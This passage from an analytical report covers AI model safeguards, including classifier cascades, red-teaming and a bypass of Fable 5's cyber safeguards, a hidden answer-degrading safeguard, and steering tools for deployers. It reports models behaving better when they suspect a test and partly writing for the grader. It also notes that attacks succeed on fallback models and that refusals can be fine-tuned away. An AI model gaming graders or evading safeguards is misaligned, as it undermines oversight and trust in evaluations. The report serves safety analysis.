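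To try to get the same two products by training, Anthropic would have had to teach one copy of the model to refuse requests in these fields or forget its skills in them, then test and run two sets of weights. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. Two safeguards that can each be on or off allow four versions of one model, whereas retraining would need a separate set of weights for each version.

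### Red-teaming at launch

Several groups attacked the cyber safeguards. Some worked on Fable itself and others on Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar classifiers.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two tasks completed, no universal jailbreak |
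| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | More than a week | A Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

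The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so the fall to 5% is good evidence that the new classifiers block more. Fallback withholds the abilities that only the newer model has but doesn't reduce the older model's risks, so an attacker switched from Fable to Opus still has a model that the automated attacker could often misuse.

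The bounty results are weaker than they look. Zero successes in 2,000 private attempts would make a success rate above about 0.15% unlikely if every attempt had been independent and equally skilled. But the participants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out heavy automation, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

The UK institute's result is more worrying because its testers worked so quickly. Within hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later they had extended it to longer tasks, where it sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps. When Fable went on sale, they could not yet reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still trying. The institute cautioned that its methods were new to this kind of task, so the time it took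 does not measure how strong the safeguards are. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand continuous attack by top experts for several days, not indefinitely.

### A bypass, a suspension and a new classifier

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using either model, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

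Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in saying so while its products were off the market. However, it also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

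The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who was using it. Vetting users can replace some of the restrictions on what a model will do.

Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only one known technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, and its figure of under 5% of sessions dates from before the change.

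Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous a request looks, from 0 to 1, and harmful requests score 0.8 or more. A threshold of 0.7 would catch all of them, but a jailbreak that lowered a request's score from 0.8 to 0.5 would get it through. A threshold of 0.4 would still stop that request, but harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7 would also fall back. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only into the margin.

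A larger margin can make the model seem worse to users. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it performed worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, traces the complaints to fallback. An outside benchmarking company found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it announces each fallback, but a program that calls the model may record the notice without anyone reading it.

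Anthropic investigated the report, negotiated with the government and trained the classifier in under three weeks. Training a refusal into the shared weights would have carried the usual risk of side effects, and it would also have made Mythos refuse the vetted defenders who use it and need help finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable alone.

The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

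- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- How many different harmful tasks does it unlock?
- How much skill and effort does an attack need?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. That low score matters more than the fact that a safeguard failed, because a classifier with a wide margin will often fail on requests that were never dangerous.

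### Narrower biology safeguards and versions 5.1 and 5.2

At launch, Fable sent almost all biology questions to Opus, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier.

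An 85% reduction means that for every 1,000 fallbacks the old classifier caused, the new one would cause about 150. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but gives no figure for how many dangerous requests it misses, so the change's effect on security is unknown.

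By August the fallback model had also been upgraded to Claude Opus 5, so a biologist whose request the classifier flagged got a stronger answer than in June. A better fallback model makes false positives less of a hindrance to legitimate users without any change to the classifier, but it also gives more help to anyone whose harmful request is sent to it.

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. Starting with a broad one let unaffected users have the model in the meantime. If the refusals had been trained into the weights, Anthropic would have had to retrain the main model each time it wanted to narrow them, which could have weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

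Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again sharing the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model is more capable, but also fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true only because Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier blocks a use it is not intended to block. A harmless request within the margin doesn't count, even though the user gets a worse answer.

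Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, a report that Fable could find vulnerabilities had led to the model's suspension. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 by its release.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and there would be 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. The 85% figure is probably the same improvement made in August, since Anthropic gave version 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

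Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a gap between their scores measures the effect of the safeguards rather than differences in training or size. On Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, which paddo says had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is a substantial loss on one kind of work, and it would not show up in an average over all users.

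Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes. Most of these organisations could only have used Fable in June.

### What a removable safeguard leaves for an attacker

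The dangerous abilities remain in Fable's weights, so an attacker who fully defeats the classifiers gets most of what Mythos can do. Fable is also trained to refuse, which doesn't remove those abilities either but gives the attacker a second obstacle. Anthropic also analyses suspicious use afterwards. To do this, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, which reduces privacy even for users who never trigger a classifier.

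Someone who stole the weights would not need to defeat the classifiers and could fine-tune away the refusal training. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by theft. It doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

Falling back to a weaker model gives attackers another opening, because an attack that fails on the stronger model may succeed on the weaker one. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Testing Mythos without its classifiers can't reveal this weakness, so tests have to include the switch between models.

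### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable had a fourth safeguard, for requests about building advanced language models. It covered work such as assembling the data and software for a model's first round of training, connecting the many computers used for training, and designing AI chips. Unlike the other three, it took effect without notifying the user or switching models. According to the original system card, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic would make Fable less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.

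Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop people who were willing to break them.

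Anthropic also had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning. An attacker can learn from each visible fallback what triggers the classifier, so the developer has to block a much wider range of requests to compensate.

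The policy drew protests within hours of the launch. Some critics objected to the secrecy. In Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calls it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues that the policy strengthens the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI points out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the company's advantage grew. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on diseases such as cancer.

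A user who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who is secretly given a weakened answer may rely on it. If a researcher's experiment then fails, they can't tell whether the idea or the advice was bad. Users also come to suspect many answers that weren't weakened, because they can't check which ones were. Mowshowitz argues that visibly falling back to Opus would be less disruptive even if it happened ten times as often, because users would know about it and still get an answer.

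Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It also warned that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Building the hidden behaviour into the weights would have been far harder. Anthropic would have had to train Fable to do badly on certain subjects, like a password-locked model, and the weakness might also have affected Anthropic's own staff and the users of Mythos. Anthropic could have undone the training in two days only if it had kept the earlier weights. Because the behaviour was easy to remove, Anthropic could correct the policy quickly, but this had also made the policy easy to adopt.

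### Promises about the model and promises about the system

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes more broadly that knowing what a developer trained a model to do is not enough to know how the product will behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude (separate from the constitutions of its classifiers) and trains the model to follow it. Under this constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so, and should not hold back deceptively. The hidden safeguard plausibly made Fable's answers do the opposite, without any change to the constitution or to the training based on it.

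Forethought worries more about interventions that a developer never discloses. The same tools could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a company or government. The developer could apply them to one political party or even one person, and withdraw them quickly. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech might press AI companies to use such tools.

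Mowshowitz offers the partial objection that every AI company already limits some answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But a trained limit is normally present in every copy of the model, so outsiders have a fair chance of finding it. A conditional intervention is harder to find. If it affects 0.03% of requests at random, an auditor who tries 1,000 requests has only a 26% chance of encountering it, and would then have to recognise the weakened answer. If it applies only to certain customers, the auditor may never encounter it.

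Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions, and to disclose any other interventions prominently. Companies could also publish a "system spec" that sets standards for the whole product, including its classifiers and steering vectors, not just the model. Forethought admits that a pledge offers fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to be needed eventually. The Fable case supports the argument that hidden interventions are feasible. It isn't evidence that undisclosed ones are common, because Anthropic had described this one in its system card, though probably few people read that far.

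### Steering the model during safety tests

Anthropic also uses steering vectors in safety testing, where no customer receives the output. Mythos 5 often recognises that it is in a safety test, which might make it behave better. To check, Anthropic's researchers subtracted vectors linked to this awareness and reran the tests.

One vector came from a single pair of sentences, one describing an AI being tested through a simulated conversation and the other describing an AI talking with a user. A second vector contrasted prompts about monitored and unmonitored outputs, and a third contrasted prompts about an AI that behaves differently when someone is watching with prompts about one that doesn't.

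The researchers applied each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.01, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. This is a small push at any one layer, though the effect can add up across layers. It barely reduced the quality of the text. Since any push might change behaviour, they also tried five control vectors made from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

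Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased several kinds of misaligned behaviour, so some of its good behaviour in tests seems to depend on suspecting that they are tests. Anthropic thinks this probably did not undermine its overall conclusions. The vectors may also encode more than this awareness. Earlier research suggests that the one built from the pair of sentences also makes a model friendlier and more conversational, which would make it hard to tell which part of the vector caused a change.

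A second experiment concerned grader awareness, the model's internal representation of being graded during training. The researchers used three vectors to steer against this awareness on coding tasks where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. Three habits in the model's messages to users became less common, and its reward for behaviour fell, which suggests the model had partly been writing for the grader. Steering mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the problem, although the researchers did not measure other effects.

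Fine-tuning would be a poor substitute for steering in these experiments. Training the model to be less aware of being tested would produce different weights from those Anthropic planned to release, and might only teach the model to hide that awareness. With a steering vector, the researchers could test the same weights with and without the awareness and compare the results directly.

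## What a deployer without the weights can use

Anthropic could subtract vectors from Mythos 5 because it holds the weights. Most deployers use a model through someone else's interface. If it returns only text, they can prompt the model, pick the best of several answers and run their own filters. If it also returns token probabilities, they can guide the choice of tokens, but OpenAI no longer provides these probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. To use steering vectors, deployers need an open-weight model or a company that will do the steering for them. Goodfire used to sell this service but has withdrawn it.

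| Tool | Text only | Text and token probabilities | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-*N* with the deployer's own scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforced output formats | If the provider offers them | If the provider offers them | Yes |
| Guiding each token | No | In part | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | If the provider offers it | If the provider offers it | Yes |
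| Steering vectors | No | No | Yes |
| Linear probes | No | No | Yes |

### Working with text alone

Prompting costs the least, and newer models follow prompts more closely. According to *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's earlier models. It is also more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files. The override tests on Gemma showed the same drawback in larger models.

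With best-of-*N*, the deployer pays for every candidate. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at a standard price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer therefore costs 0.7 cents, and eight answers cost 5.6 cents if the deployer pays the full input price each time. Scoring can be much cheaper. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, can read the prompt and one answer for 0.015 cents, about 2% of the cost of writing that answer. Any reasoning before the answer or the score would cost extra. The deployer can request all eight answers at once, but the user still waits for the slowest one.

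A deployer can also use classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. Since June 2026, a request to OpenAI can return moderation scores for both along with the answer, without a separate call. These scores won't cover the deployer's own rules, such as "never quote a delivery date". To check those, a deployer could use OpenAI's Decisions interface, which answers up to 400 set questions about a text in one request, or run a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

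In April 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4, an open-weight guard model with 12 billion weights. In Meta's own tests on English text, it caught 69% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. If the English rates held for a million requests of which 100 were harmful, the guard would flag 69 of the harmful requests and about 110,000 harmless ones. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than Meta's tests, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. The deployer could send flagged requests to a better classifier instead of refusing them, as Anthropic does in its cascade, but that classifier would not receive the 31 harmful requests that the guard missed.

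A deployer who filters the output must also decide when to check it. If the deployer checks only complete answers, users can't read anything until the model has finished. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait, but a user may see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier flags it.

### Borrowing a small model's fine-tuning

Token probabilities let a deployer imitate fine-tuning on a model that only the provider can train. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. It uses two versions of a small model, one fine-tuned and one not, and adds the difference between their logits to those of a large model:

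new logit = large model's logit + (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

Suppose there are three possible next tokens.

| Token | Large model | Small untuned | Small tuned | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

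Fine-tuning lowered the small model's logit for A by 1 and raised its logit for B by 1. Proxy-tuning makes the same changes to the large model's logits, so B now has the higher logit. This is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned small model's, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Proxy-tuning is therefore a form of guided decoding whose score comes from an earlier round of fine-tuning.

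Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 70-billion-weight base version of Llama 2, using a pair of 7-billion-weight models. It closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's fine-tuned version across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Running the two small models adds about 20% to the computation for each token. All three models need the same vocabulary for the subtraction to be meaningful.

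They also tried it on a closed model, GPT-3.5, whose interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Small models trained on newer text improved its accuracy on questions about recent events. Long answers are harder because the correction differs at every token, while a provider that accepts logit biases (numbers the deployer adds to chosen tokens' logits) typically applies one set to the whole answer. A 300-token answer could therefore take 300 requests.

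### What OpenAI still offers

The GPT-3.5 experiment would not work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for that model's release in September 2026 lists log probabilities and custom sampling settings among the features it does not support. Other GPT-6 models accept these settings only with reasoning switched off. Deployers can switch it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. On the first three, they therefore have to choose between reasoning and guiding the tokens. The November entry for GPT-6.2 lists no change to this.

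Access had become unreliable before then. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but often gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives, which proxy-tuning needs. In August 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias, token probabilities and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens) as unsupported for reasoning models.

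OpenAI still enforces output formats. With Structured Outputs, which GPT-6 supports, a deployer supplies a template for the answer and the system rules out tokens that would break it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a more flexible version, in which the deployer writes a grammar and any text the model sends to a tool must fit it. This is guided decoding carried out by the provider, but it controls only the form of an answer, so valid JSON can still contain false or harmful text. A steering vector for JSON weakened refusals in Llama-2, so a deployer who enforces a format should test refusals again with the format switched on.

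Fine-tuning is disappearing too. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is closing its self-serve service in three steps:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

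Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they were built on, which can happen fairly soon. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. A deployer who relies on OpenAI's self-serve tools will soon have to change behaviour at inference time, even if retraining would work better, though other providers may allow more fine-tuning.

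The "mid-turn steering" in the new interface only lets a user send further instructions while the model is working, so it is prompting in this report's terms.

### Steering on a deployer's own hardware

A deployer who downloads an open-weight model can use every tool in the table, and much of the software is free. The toolkit from Miehling and colleagues at IBM covers prompts, weights, activations and decoding in one library. It splits a steering method into four parts, which compute the direction, choose the layers, change the activations, and control when the change applies. This last part, the gate, is always open in plain vector addition but opens only for certain requests in CAST. Developers can also combine methods. On a small Qwen model, the researchers combined a method that increases attention to instructions with a guided search over possible answers, and this balanced truthful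 and informative answers better than either method alone.

Other libraries for working with activations include TransformerLens, pyvene and EasySteer. Deployers may not need to train their own sparse autoencoders, since Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provides interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion weights.

Better software doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to steer. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026), the software engineer Goedecke calls steering a "middle class" idea, because large AI companies can train their models instead and ordinary users of an interface can't reach the activations. Those who can steer often find that a prompt is enough. Goedecke saw some hope in DwarfStar 4, a program with built-in steering that runs the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a user's own computer. But its first example was controlling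 how wordy the model is, which a prompt can do as well. A month later, however, Anthropic named steering vectors among the methods it might use to weaken some of Fable's answers, so at least one large company considered them for a product.

### Ramp's experience

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, built a public website where visitors choose a concept and chat with a model steered towards it. *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* says Ramp's engineers compute each steering vector from about 70 pairs of sentences that differ only in topic. One pair contrasts tracking receipts and expenses with tracking workouts and exercises.

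The engineers started with Qwen 2.5 7B and had three problems. Strong steering made the model switch to Chinese mid-answer, and the model became incoherent fairly quickly, especially with abstract concepts. Strengths that worked for the concept "Ramp" also did not work for others, because the vectors had different lengths.

Ramp then moved to Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In most layers a token can use only the 1,024 tokens around it, but every sixth layer is "global" and covers the whole text. The engineers tried every combination of eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, producing 1,280 answers. They used a language model to judge each one, and the table shows the share that were unusable, for example because they were endlessly repetitive.

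| Layers steered | Strength | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 global layers, evenly spaced | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 layers in the middle | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 layers, middle to late | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 layers, middle to late | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 candidate layers | 0.35 | 73% |

Ramp chose the five global layers. Some of their advantage may come from adding the vector fewer times, since five additions at 0.75 total 3.75, while 38 additions at 0.35 total 13.3. But position also matters. Steering the 12 late layers produced over six times as many unusable answers as steering the 12 middle ones, even though the late layers received a smaller total (6.6 versus 9.0).

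The final website offers strengths of 0.55, 0.75 and 1, so its "strong" setting is higher than any strength in this test. Each setting in the test had only around 30 answers, and Ramp presents its choice as a practical default, not a general rule. The engineers don't report comparing steering with a prompt or testing whether it made the model worse at other tasks.

Ramp couldn't justify paying for idle GPUs for an experiment that earns no money, but loading Gemma from scratch took 60 to 120 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of the GPU's memory cut this to between 5 and 12 seconds. Every visitor uses the same weights, so the system then only has to load the vector for the chosen concept.

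### Hosted steering

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried to offer steering without this work. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) argued that developers could turn a feature for conciseness up or down by degrees, rather than only prompting for a shorter answer. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire called this "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but recommended real fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

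A month later Goodfire launched Ember, an interface for steering two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Customers didn't have to handle the weights. They could describe the behaviour they wanted, and Ember would suggest which features to adjust and how strongly. Goodfire also promoted Ember as a defence against jailbreaks, since it could strengthen a refusal feature whenever it detected an attack.

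Selling access to activations also created a new way to misuse a model. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features linked to harmful content, filtered inputs and outputs, and considered requests from safety researchers to study the removed features. Such limits work only on a hosted service, since anyone running the same Llama model on their own computer can steer it in any direction.

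By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the interface, giving no reason in the notice. That month Myra Deng, its head of product, said in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that steering with the company's first interface "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning, and that Goodfire had gone back to research. Deng did not say that this was why the service closed, but it seems a likely part of the explanation. Deng's assessment agrees with AxBench, where sparse autoencoder features, the kind Ember used, steered far worse than either prompting or fine-tuning.

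Detection lasted longer than steering as a commercial use. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten uses Goodfire's methods to find personal information in users' queries, so that it doesn't pass private data on to other companies. Rakuten needs to mark the exact words in both English and Japanese, and it can't train on real customers' data. In the same interview, Goodfire steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, into using youth slang while it looked for a bug in code. The model could still use its tools, but Goodfire's Mark Bissell called the demonstration fragile.

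Goodfire has since launched Silico, a research platform that costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. It is meant for people who study and train models, not for deployers who want to adjust a trait such as conciseness. Neuronpedia, a research website, still offers hosted steering. Its users can apply existing features or their own vectors to the models it hosts, in a browser or from a program. This is useful for testing an idea before renting GPUs, but a deployer can't use it to steer a closed model such as GPT-6.

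### Safeguards after release

Open weights give deployers all these tools, but they also let anyone run the model without the original developer's monitors, filters and steering vectors. A developer can publish a guard model alongside the weights, as Meta does, but can't make people use it.

Every copy of a model comes with its refusal training, but further training can unintentionally weaken the refusals, as Cao and colleagues found with training on secure, harmless code. Someone who is trying to remove the refusals can take as long as they like, with no provider watching.

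Developers can make a model's weights harder to alter. Circuit-breaking did this for Le and colleagues' password-locked model, but the researchers later restored the hidden ability by using the password. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist others.

Leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after initial training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

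The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the training had left out. The developer also has to choose which subjects to filter before training begins. Anthropic can switch off a classifier on Mythos for vetted biologists, but doing that wouldn't restore knowledge a model never learned.
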